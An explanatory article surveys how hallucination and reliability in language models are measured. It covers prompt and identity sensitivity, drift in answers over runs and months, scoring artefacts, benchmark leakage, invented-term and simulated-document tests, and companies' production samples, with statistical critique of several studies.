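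If identity had no effect, each model would be equally likely to fall on either side. At least 20 of the 25 models would fall on a given side about 0.2% of the time, and at least 14 would about 35% of the time. The study is therefore decent evidence that a user's description changes how a model writes, but weak evidence that it changes which facts the model selects. It also doesn't measure whether the facts are true. A model that gave two people different sets of five true facts would score lower without hallucinating.

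The identity a user states can also change how much a model writes. On 50 medical questions, Sadi and colleagues found that answers were about 45% longer when the user claimed to be a patient, physician or researcher than when the user gave no identity. If each statement in an answer is equally likely to be false, a longer answer is more likely to contain at least one error.

Some evidence suggests that cues about a user's identity affect a model's answers more than its underlying knowledge. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) added such cues to TruthfulQA questions and found that Llama 3.3 70B's answers changed while its internal representation of the facts remained highly stable.

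### Earlier turns as part of the wording

A chat model normally receives the earlier conversation along with each new message, so two people who type the same question can give it very different text. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 99% of a set of general factual questions correctly with no earlier conversation and 95% after a discussion of chakras. Its error rate therefore rose from 1% to 5%. After an "opposite day" prompt, its accuracy was 12%, presumably because it was following the prompt.

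Fan and colleagues' main test, HalluHard, uses longer exchanges that start from 950 questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. A second model writes two follow-up questions in place of a user, and the tested model has to cite sources for its claims. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims whose source doesn't exist or doesn't support them, except in coding, where it is the share of responses with at least one invented package, function or similar item. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, averaged 60% across the four areas without web search and 30% with it.

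Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn on the tasks that required citations. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own mistakes. This is plausible, but only 3% to 20% of the false references in models' first answers reappeared later in the conversation, depending on the model, and the follow-up questions may have been harder. A better test would be to correct the first answer before asking the same follow-up question.

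In coding conversations, the confabulation rate fell as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues explain that users started with broad requests to build something and moved on to fixing a particular function, which left less room for invention. A long conversation can evidently help if it makes the task more specific.

Errors can also build up within a single answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, split long answers into separate claims and measured how often an unsupported claim followed another one. The last column below follows from his other figures:

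| Model | Ratio of the two risks | Unsupported claim after a supported one | Unsupported claim after an unsupported one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.08 | 74% | about 80% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.71 | 29% | about 50% |

The larger model was less likely to make an unsupported claim in both situations, even though the ratio grows with size and Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable. On another test, a 32-billion-weight model's answers deteriorated faster than the 0.6-billion-weight model's but were still much more accurate at the end. Its hallucination rate rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end, while the smaller model's rose from 63% to about 72%.

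Errors could cluster simply because some topics are harder than others. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and errors still clustered. He also intervened while models were writing, making them less likely to pick tokens where they disagreed unusually strongly with a stronger model. This reduced later unsupported claims by 35–74% in six models. The experiment shows that token choices partway through an answer affect what follows, but some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge.

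If models do build on their own errors, a user who doubts an answer would do better to ask again in a new conversation, where the earlier answer isn't part of the model's input.

### How much is an artefact of the test?

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. Many older tests score a response by searching for an answer in an exact format, or by comparing the probabilities of the answer options without letting the model write anything. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these methods exaggerate the sensitivity. They gave seven models six tests, each with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer format, and used a language model to grade the answers by meaning.

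The difference was dramatic. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Grading by meaning cut the standard deviation to 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the regraded scores. Twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the range is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

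This is strong evidence that many large swings in overall accuracy were artefacts. It doesn't dispose of prompt multiplicity, which concerns individual questions. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of 50 questions from each test, with one model answering each question under all 12 templates:

| Test | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
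| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, even when people graded the answers by meaning. Hua and colleagues take the consistent results on the other 73% as a sign that templates hardly matter, but on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the results were inconsistent nearly half the time. Even more answers may have changed, because a model that gave 12 different wrong answers to a question would count as consistent. But some of the changes may be run-to-run variation, which can occur even at temperature zero.

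The objection applies more strongly to Ganesh and colleagues. Their models never wrote free answers, and the scoring relied on the probabilities of the answer options, much like the methods Hua and colleagues criticize, so the 60% ambiguity on Med-HALT shouldn't be applied to ordinary chat.

Using a language model as a grader could add another source of sensitivity to wording, a concern that *JudgeSense* (2026) raises. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two models to pick the better of two responses, using two equivalent sets of instructions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both sets on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. However, choosing the better response is harder than checking an answer against a reference, and scores on ARC-Challenge barely changed when Hua and colleagues swapped one grader for another.

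Some of the variation between wordings may come from paraphrases that change the meaning, which automatic checks can miss. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reworded grading instructions scored 0.93 out of 1 for similarity on an automatic measure, but people rated their equivalence at an average of only 76 out of 100. Bad paraphrases can't explain all of the variation, though. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites a study that used hand-checked paraphrases and still found high variability in models' predictions. Kim and colleagues also checked their paraphrases for equivalence, and most of the wrong answers in their study became right under at least one variation.

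### What a score from one wording is worth

A model's score on one wording of a set of questions is usually a fair estimate of how often it will be wrong on similar questions in a similar format, provided the grader judges answers by their meaning. It is a poor estimate for questions with missing details or false premises, or for the third turn of a conversation.

The error rate also doesn't show which questions the model reliably gets right. If a model has the same error rate e (up to 50%) under two wordings, the share of questions it answers correctly under only one of them can range from zero to 2e. At an error rate of 30%, up to 60% of the questions could change between right and wrong when the wording changes. At 5%, the limit is 10%, so more accurate models have less room for this kind of instability.

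Testing more wordings helps only if researchers report more than the average. In the ten-question example, the average is 70%, but the model was right under both wordings on 50% of the questions and under at least one on 90%. The average suits someone who will ask each question once. The 50% matters more to a company that needs every customer to get the right answer, however they phrase the question. The 90% is useful mainly to someone who can recognize the correct answer when they see it.

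An average across wordings can also hide one bad wording. If a model scores 72% on each of nine wordings and 52% on a tenth, its average is 70%, but people who use the tenth will get wrong answers 48% of the time instead of 28%.

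## How answers change from run to run and month to month

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three attempts at one prompt, most likely because of sampling. A new answer a month later could have the same cause, but the company might also have altered the model, or the fact itself might have changed. The cause matters because asking again can expose a random guess but doesn't help if the fact changed after the training cutoff.

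| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Answers differ within minutes and become much more alike at temperature zero |
| Rounding on the server | Answers differ at temperature zero but become identical when the software fixes the order of the arithmetic |
| Cost-saving under heavy load | Errors rise at busy hours, but not in a copy of the model on a private computer |
| Silent change | Behavior shifts on a particular date under the same model name |
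| Announced replacement | The shift coincides with a release, and the old snapshot behaves as before |
| Changed search results | The software fetched different pages, and the variation stops when search is off |
| Changed facts | The model's answer used to be correct |

Few studies can check more than one or two of these. The private copy, for example, is available only for open-weight models.

### Repeats at temperature zero

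The best evidence about these causes concerns rounding. Thinking Machines attributes varying answers at temperature zero mainly to changes in load, which alter the size of the batch of requests that a server processes together. A common explanation had been that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes the company's finding that this is not the main problem, because the calculation behind an answer typically contains no step where it could happen.

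Thinking Machines then wrote software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *The Unseen Variable* reports that with this software, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights gave the same answer in all 1,000 runs of the test prompt, instead of 80 different answers. This is unusually strong evidence because the researchers removed the suspected cause and the effect disappeared.

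The finding doesn't mean that answers get worse when servers are busy, since there is no obvious reason for a rounding difference to favor the wrong token. Load would reduce accuracy only if something else happened, such as the company sending some requests to a cheaper version of the model.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to GPT-4o mini, hosted by OpenAI, and to Llama 3.1 8B, run on a single local processor. At temperature zero, the number of different texts divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama. In 30 runs, that would be about seven different texts from GPT-4o mini and three from Llama.

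Llama's greater consistency may reflect a difference between the two models rather than the local setup. Its remaining variation is also puzzling, because the local software handled one request at a time, which rules out batch size as the cause. The measure counts two texts as different even if only one word differs, and many of the prompts, such as a request for advice on starting a vegetable garden, have no single right answer.

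Repeated runs can differ in accuracy too, at least in chat products. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) cites an audit in which Makhortykh and colleagues gave three chatbots prompts based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. When they repeated the prompts in new chats, the responses differed in accuracy for up to 53% of the prompts.

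### Does accuracy follow the working week?

Some users suspect that chatbots get worse at busy times of day. To test this, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one GPT-4o snapshot the same physics problem ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They collected 6,930 answers, with a gap of about a day.

The problem, from the German Physics Olympiad, asks how long two batteries can power two light bulbs in various circuits. Only one of its four options is correct. The model earned a quarter of a point for each option it correctly chose or left out, and it averaged 0.632 out of 1. Its score showed no clear trend over the three months (p = 0.30).

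Tschisgale and Wulff then averaged each set of ten answers and searched the averages for cycles with Fourier analysis, which breaks a series down into regular waves. Six frequencies stood out, with periods between 8.6 hours and 7.3 days. The researchers attribute 20.3% of the variance of the averaged series to these cycles, and calculate that the cycles together move the score by 0.139 from lowest to highest. They suggest a possible cause, that companies save computing power at busy times, for instance by sending requests to a compressed version of the model, but say they haven't shown this.

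The study's own figures give good reason to doubt that the cycles exist at all. The scores of single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260. If only random variation between runs were at work, the average of ten answers should have a variance of

0.260² ÷ 10 ≈ 0.0068

The paper doesn't state the variance that the averages actually had, but it follows from other figures. The six cycles have a combined power of 0.00139, which the researchers equate with 20.3% of the variance, so the total must be

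0.00139 ÷ 0.203 ≈ 0.0069

The averages therefore varied almost exactly as much as we would expect by chance. If real cycles had accounted for a fifth of the variance, the total would have been about 0.0083, roughly three standard errors higher.

Chance could also have produced the six peaks. The analysis covered about 87 frequencies, and each had a 5% chance of passing the significance test by luck. The paper describes no correction for testing so many frequencies. Chance alone would produce about four false peaks on average, and six or more about a quarter of the time.

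The peaks don't fit a daily rhythm especially well either, since none of them is at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain that a daily cycle whose shape changes over the week would instead produce peaks on either side of 24 hours, and the peak at 21.0 hours is where such a cycle would put one. But their general formula allows a peak at every multiple of one-seventh of a cycle per day. That is about every third frequency in the analysis, so any peak would have been close to an allowed frequency.

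The study has stronger evidence for stability. Allowing for sampling error, the snapshot's true average on this problem probably varied over the three months with a standard deviation of no more than about 0.03. It is unclear how far this stability extends to hallucination. A wrong answer about light bulbs is usually a reasoning error rather than an invented fact, and a model could be stable on one physics problem while its answers about obscure people changed. Tschisgale and Wulff propose a good test of the load theory, comparing hosted models with local copies that other users can't slow down.

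### When a fixed snapshot changes

Two later studies used the same GPT-4o snapshot, dated 6 August 2024, and found large changes in its answers. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked it about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The model said yes to pulling the lever in 30% of 1,000 runs on 5 March 2026, but in only 14% of 100 runs of the identical prompt nine days later. A gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, and the rates were stable within each session.

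Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or in other software around the model. Himmelreich hadn't recorded OpenAI's system fingerprint, which might have shown whether the company had altered its setup between the two dates.

In the second session, 69% of the model's replies to the original prompt were refusals or gave no clear answer. When Himmelreich described the scenario instead of just naming it, the same snapshot answered "yes" in all 100 runs. The model could evidently answer the question, but the original wording often led it not to. Its moral views had not obviously changed, and counting only "yes" replies could easily make more frequent refusals look like a change of opinion.

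*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an even more abrupt change. The study used GPT-4o as an evaluator and measured its influence on the preferences of AI agents. The main measure averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs of the same protocol in June. The researchers checked that they had used the same snapshot and concluded that only an unannounced update could plausibly explain the difference.

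Sampling can be ruled out, because sixteen runs are very unlikely to divide perfectly by month by accident. A silent update is harder to establish, because the eight results of exactly zero could also occur if the model began formatting its replies in a way that the researchers' software couldn't read. That would still be a change in behavior, but a far less interesting one. Reading the raw replies would show which explanation is right.

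Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, took several measurements of the same model, which makes the change easier to describe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered matching questions about moral dilemmas in June and August 2026, under the same snapshot name:

| Measure | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the order of the options | 0.176 | 0.091 |
| Effect of asking "oppose" instead of "approve" | 0.273 | 0.273 |
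| Runs with written reasoning, at the low setting | 59% | 0% |

The first two rows give the size of each effect without its direction. The effect of option order halved, while the effect of the verb stayed the same to three decimal places. A researcher tracking only the verb would have concluded that nothing had changed. The model also began to refuse to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care. The first row is based on only 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons found drops of 41% and 48%.

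Huang found no notice of these changes and argues that going from frequent reasoning to none is a bigger change than the minor differences Anthropic warns about. The data cannot show which part of the system changed.

Not every model changed this much. Huang also sent identical prompts to three other models on two occasions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time after two weeks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 97.5% of the time after four weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time after 3 to 14 days, but its average position on the dilemmas moved by just 0.001 because changes in opposite directions almost exactly offset each other, much as they did when Ganesh and colleagues varied the prompt.

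### A month of chat apps

Chat app users usually can't request a particular model snapshot, as developers can, so Vasilyev tested the apps themselves. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, five chatbot configurations scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents, from −5 to +5, and of 15 hypothetical reforms, from 1 to 5. Each configuration did this twice a day in new chats, one immediately after the other. The study collected 16,500 scores.

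For the presidential actions, two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude models and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral's chatbot. Runs on consecutive days differed by an average of 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Both runs on a given day listed the actions in the same random order, and the order changed the next day. Vasilyev attributes most of the increase to the new order, probably correctly, since one more day of news should hardly affect the assessment of a decision made years earlier.

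The later days give a cleaner estimate because the order differed between every pair of days. As the gap between runs grew from one day to 25, the average difference rose by another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral. Even after 25 days, a Claude or Gemini model's scores were closer to its own earlier scores than to the same-day scores of another company's model.

The slow average drift conceals three sudden changes:

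| Chatbot | Period | Change in its answers | What a user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | From 27 September | Average confidence in scores of actions fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5, and comments on them became about three times as long | A renamed option, then a missing one |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days in September | Comments were 16% longer and reforms scored lower | A later training cutoff, if the user asked for it |
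| Claude Opus 5 (high effort) | Five days in September | Scores of zero for actions rose from 0.3% to 8% | Nothing |

The explanation for Mistral is in the company's release notes. Mistral was merging two versions of its interface and moved accounts to the new one in phases from 14 September. Two people who asked the same question on the same day could therefore have been using different systems.

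The evidence for the other two is less direct. Sonnet 5 gave its training cutoff as August 2026 on the unusual days and January 2026 on nearly all the others, which suggests that Anthropic served a different model or configuration under the same name. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but these changed at the same time as its scores and comments. The Opus 5 episode ended the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev picked out the five odd days after seeing the data, which tends to exaggerate a difference, but 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly between all days before the release and all days after it.

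None of this shows that the chatbots became more or less accurate, because there is no known correct answer about the long-term effect of a presidency. A version of the study that tested accuracy would need questions with known answers, and should ask them in the same order on different days.

### Replaced models and lost abilities

Companies also replace models openly. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, followed four GPT models for 18 months on one task, predicting a material's bandgap from its chemical formula. The bandgap is the energy that an electron needs before it can carry current. The last column below gives the furthest that a model's error strayed from its own average:

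| Model | Average error (electronvolts) | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

Venugopal and colleagues attribute the 43% to OpenAI's 20 November 2024 change to the model offered under the same name. They call the update undocumented but also cite OpenAI as a source for it, so it may have been one of the announced replacements. Using a fixed snapshot would presumably have avoided the change.

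The other three figures are harder to interpret. The researchers took the most common of ten answers for each material, which reduces random variation without removing it. Without a second test on the same day, we can't know whether a 9% deviation is unusual. The largest deviation also tends to grow with the number of test dates, even if nothing changes.

The best-known early study of replaced models is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kaplan (2026) recounts in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that they reported large changes on several tasks. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become less capable, because it can also result from a change in behavior. Suppose a new version starts to put formatting marks around its computer code, and the grader is a program that can't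 run code containing those marks. The score would fall sharply even if the code were as good as before.

Huang makes a similar point about Sonnet 4.6. At the highest reasoning setting, it still produced about 80% as much reasoning in August as in June, so it could still reason at length, but when it did so had changed. To tell a lost ability from a change in behavior, a researcher can adjust the prompt or the grader for the new version and see whether the old score returns, much as Himmelreich's fuller description of the trolley problem brought back clear answers.

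The objection is a good answer to headlines about models getting dumber, but it is less reassuring to users. If a company's software needs code without formatting marks, the new version will break it by adding them, whatever abilities the model retains. Likewise, a model that starts abstaining less often will give users more false answers.

### When the fact changes

A closed-book model's correct answer can also become wrong if the facts change and the answer stays the same. For example, when Andy Burnham took office, his predecessor's name stopped being the correct answer to "Who is the UK's prime minister?"

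In its first test of AI chatbots, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that out-of-date answers were among their main weaknesses. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its fact checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. For the first report, the team marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

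The models answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave a single answer to questions whose answer depends on which UK nation the user lives in. Full Fact also reports a few clear inconsistencies, including one case where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

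A model can answer a question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday even if nothing has changed. Suppose a model gets a particular question wrong at random in 10% of runs. If it were asked once a day for ten weeks, it would give about seven wrong answers, and its answer would switch between right and wrong about 12 times.

Testers would need to ask each question several times a day to tell daily changes apart from sampling variation. If a chatbot gave the wrong answer in nine of ten runs on Sunday and in none of ten on Monday, something other than sampling probably changed. If testers had also saved the pages the chatbot fetched, they could check whether the search results were responsible.

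Twenty-two questions are also too few to give a precise error rate for civic information, so the results are more useful as examples of what goes wrong. Errors that confuse the rules of the UK's four nations are especially likely to persist, so a chatbot that gives the English rule to a user in Scotland may do so every day.

### A paired test

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same 500 questions in May and in June, with these invented results:

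| | Right in June | Wrong in June |
|---|---|---|
| Right in May | 370 | 30 |
| Wrong in May | 20 | 80 |

The score fell from 400 right answers to 390, or from 80% to 78%. To find out whether this could be chance, the researcher can ignore the 450 questions on which the outcome stayed the same, since they contribute nothing to the difference. If the model was equally accurate in both months, each of the other 50 was as likely to turn right as to turn wrong, like the toss of a coin. The test compares the gap between the two groups with the gap that chance would typically produce:

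z = (30 − 20) ÷ √(30 + 20) ≈ 1.41

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16, meaning that a model with unchanged accuracy would show a gap at least this large about one time in six. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives 0.20. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.8 points to a rise of 0.8, so the result doesn't show whether the model got worse or stayed the same, and even a fall of four points would be compatible with the data.

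With 50 changed outcomes, the split would have to be at least 32 to 18 to reach the usual 5% threshold. The same proportions would also reach it with 2,000 questions, where 120 answers would turn wrong, 80 would turn right, and the p-value would be about 0.005.

Comparing the answers question by question makes the test much more sensitive. With only the two scores, 80% and 78%, a researcher would have to treat them as results from separate sets of questions, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points instead of 2.8.

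The test shows only whether accuracy changed on average. To judge whether 50 changed outcomes is a lot, the researcher also needs what Kaplan calls a null test, a comparison of the model with itself when nothing has changed. Kaplan notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou did something close to this and found that the same version gave different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. At those rates, between 14 and 35 of 500 answers would change even if the model stayed the same. The number that switch between right and wrong should be smaller, because some changes would replace one wrong answer with another.

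If this model were equally consistent, 50 switches would suggest that something had changed between May and June, even though the average had barely moved. But newer models can be much less consistent, as Luna's results show, so the researcher should measure how often this model's outcomes switch between runs. The simplest way is to ask all 500 questions twice in May. If about 50 outcomes differ between those two runs, the 50 switches between May and June are not evidence of a change.

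## What different tests can measure, and how precisely

OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 39% of the AA-Omniscience questions when Jackson and colleagues tested it without search in 2025. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave it multiple-choice questions about the day's news with search on, and it got 85% right. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the model's release, 4.5% of the claims GPT-5's thinking version made in ordinary ChatGPT conversations were wrong.

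All three figures can be correct, because the questions came from different sources. The source determines what a score measures, while the number of questions and how independent they are determine how much to trust the score.

### Fixed question sets

Most tests give every model the same fixed list of questions. This makes scores easy to compare, but the list can leak into training data, and a model may then recall the test's answer instead of knowing the subject. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) cites a study in which models guessed a missing answer option from the MMLU test word for word 52–57% of the time. It also cites a study in which a model with only 13 billion weights matched GPT-4's scores on leaked tests because its training data contained reworded or translated questions, which the usual checks for leaked text don't catch.

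Leakage makes a model look more reliable than it is. If a model is wrong on 40% of new questions but has memorized the answers to a tenth of the test, its measured error rate will be 36%.

The obvious defense is to keep test data secret. Jackson and colleagues released only part of their question set, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, tests models in a closed environment on data their developers can't see. Its first tasks involve images. Secrecy is harder with hosted models because testers have to send the questions to the company that runs the model, though they can withhold the answers.

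Testers sometimes keep only the questions that current models often get wrong. Jackson and colleagues tried each candidate question on models from many leading labs and used the results to make the final set challenging. This keeps a test useful for longer, but its error rate is then a poor guide to the error rate on ordinary questions.

The filter can also treat models unequally. Suppose models A and B each get 800 of 1,000 candidate questions right, and 100 of each model's 200 errors are on the same questions. If the testers keep only the 200 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally good. Filtering with many models spreads this disadvantage among them, but models released later still have an advantage because the filter never targeted their mistakes. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% in 2025 to 67% by September 2026. The newer models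 surely know more, but some of the rise may come from this advantage.

Chance adds to the effect. A model that answers a question correctly on half its runs may fail it during filtering and then pass it in the real test, even though the model has not changed.

### Invented terms

A model can't have memorized an answer to a question about something that doesn't exist, so any description it gives is wrong. *PhantomBench*, published in June 2026, uses such questions. Its software takes real names apart and recombines the pieces, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" and conference titles into "Methods in Intelligent Human". The researchers discarded every combination that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, books and papers, leaving 62,411 invented terms and names.

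They then asked models whether each item exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. Any reply other than an abstention counted as a hallucination. A language model graded the replies, and on a sample of 120 it agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

Six widely used small models hallucinated on 16% of the questions about whether something exists and 33% of those about what it means. The differences between models were much larger, from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers also compared models of different sizes on smaller sets of about 1,000 items each. These are averages over the four kinds of question:

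| Model | Invented terms | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% | 21% |

The Qwen models improved steadily with size up to 14 billion weights, but the largest lost most of that gain. The larger Llama model hallucinated two to four times as often as the smaller one.

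Very large models may do worse on *PhantomBench* because they are worse at recognizing what they don't know, or just because they are more willing to answer anything. The small Llama model also abstained fairly often on common, real concepts, so some of its good score comes from a general tendency to abstain. The researchers didn't report the same comparison for the two largest models, which would have helped to separate the explanations. Dasu and colleagues, who did include solvable controls, found that larger models hallucinated somewhat less on fictional software packages, so hallucination doesn't always rise with model size.

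Training on a specialist subject had mixed effects:

| Invented terms | General model | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Gemma 3 4B: 90% | MedGemma 4B: 47% |
| Medical | Mistral 7B: 67% | BioMistral 7B: 76% |
| Legal | Mistral 7B: 64% | SaulLM 7B: 90% |

One medical model's error rate was just over half its base model's, while the other medical model and the legal one did worse than the general model they came from. Training a model on legal documents teaches it to write fluently about legal terms but doesn't necessarily teach it which terms are fake.

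The test misses errors inside abstentions. The researchers read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found that 11 (17%) contained a false statement about a related concept. The test also can't show whether a model's answers about real things are right. The researchers argue that invented terms are a good stand-in for rare ones, because models' abstention rates on the two had a correlation of 0.755, compared with 0.322 for invented and common terms. Squaring 0.755 gives 0.57, so the rate on invented terms accounts for about 57% of the variance in the rate on rare ones.

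### Simulated documents

Many companies want a model to answer questions from their own files, and a closed-book test is little use for measuring this. In Roig's RIKER test, a program fills a database with invented tenants, rents, employees and sales visits, then uses templates to write leases, field reports and staff evaluations that agree with it. Because the database already contains the answer to every question, scoring needs neither human annotators nor a grader model. If a set of documents leaks, the program can generate another.

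About a tenth of the questions test whether the model makes up an answer. Some are about a person who appears in none of the documents, and others are about a detail missing from a document, such as the pet deposit in a lease without a pet clause.

Finding facts in documents and admitting when they are absent are separate skills. In a follow-up with more probes, DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly answered 95% of questions about facts in the documents but invented answers to 17% of the probes. GLM-4.5 did about as well on the facts but invented answers to only 2% of the probes. The amount of text also matters. GLM-4.6 invented answers to 10% of the probes when given about 32,000 tokens of documents and 79% when given about 200,000.

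Documents written from templates are tidier than real ones, with no illegible scans or contradictory amendments. Roig therefore treats a good score as necessary but not sufficient. A system that can't find the rent in a simulated lease will presumably fail on a real one, but a system that can find it may still fail on real leases.

### Fresh questions

Suzgun and colleagues avoided leakage by asking about news that was only hours old. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, a language model wrote 25 five-option questions from the latest reporting of each of six BBC services. Six chatbots with web search enabled answered all 2,100 questions.

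Gemini 3 Flash came first with 95.6%, followed by Grok 4 with 95.0%. Gemini 3 Flash had also generated the questions, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from so small a gap.

Across all six chatbots, accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the regional services but 79.3% for Hindi, so a Hindi question was about twice as likely to get a wrong answer. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Without the weakest chatbot, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% elsewhere, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026).

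The chatbots read Hindi well enough, but their searches often found an English page on the same subject with different details. In one case, the BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%. A chatbot found an English industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. Some of the gap arose because BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots did worse on in every language. The researchers also sent all their queries from the United States, which may have favored English pages.

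A closed-book test could not have shown this. Accuracy on the US and Canada questions fell by 31 to 46 points when search was switched off. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 39% followed a search that found nothing useful, and 33% came from a related source with different details.

But a wrong answer here is often not a confabulation. The chatbot that answered "10%" had a source for it. In another 9% of the errors, the chatbot had found the right information but got the format of its answer wrong. The options also didn't include "I don't know", so a chatbot whose search had failed could only guess or break the rules.

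The multiple-choice format also raises the chatbots' scores. When the researchers asked one day's questions in both formats, accuracy was 87% with options and about 71% without them, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. In a smaller test, adding false premises to the questions lowered accuracy from 88–96% to 19–70%.

Questions about new stories soon become easier to answer as other sites copy the stories, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. The choice of the BBC can also affect the results, because the BBC blocks some AI companies from collecting its pages. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cited it. Some of the difference between chatbots may reflect which companies respect the block.

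### Samples of real use

None of these designs can show how often ordinary users get a wrong answer, because ordinary users ask about other things. The companies that run chatbots can sample real conversations, and they publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (2025) has one of the clearest examples. These are the results with web browsing on:

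| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

In the middle columns, 4.5% of the thinking model's claims were wrong and it made 7.2 correct claims per response, which works out to roughly one wrong claim for every three responses. Only 4.8% of its responses contained a major error, so most of the wrong claims must have been minor or bunched together in a few bad responses. The 4.8% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of the risk for someone who needs every detail to be right.

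A language model with web access graded the claims. When people independently checked the claims it had extracted, they agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Even so, the 25% disagreement rate is far higher than the error rates in the table, so the ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the percentages.

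OpenAI also chose the conversations, the grader and the definition of a major error, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the conversations are private. Changing any of these could move the figures a lot. The news site Aigazine reports that a later OpenAI card, for GPT-5.2, listed GPT-5 Thinking with a rate of 1.1% for wrong claims and 7.3% for responses with a major error. If so, the first rate fell to a quarter of its earlier value and the second rose by half, though the model was nominally the same. Comparing GPT-5.2's figures with the old card would therefore give a misleading idea of the progress.

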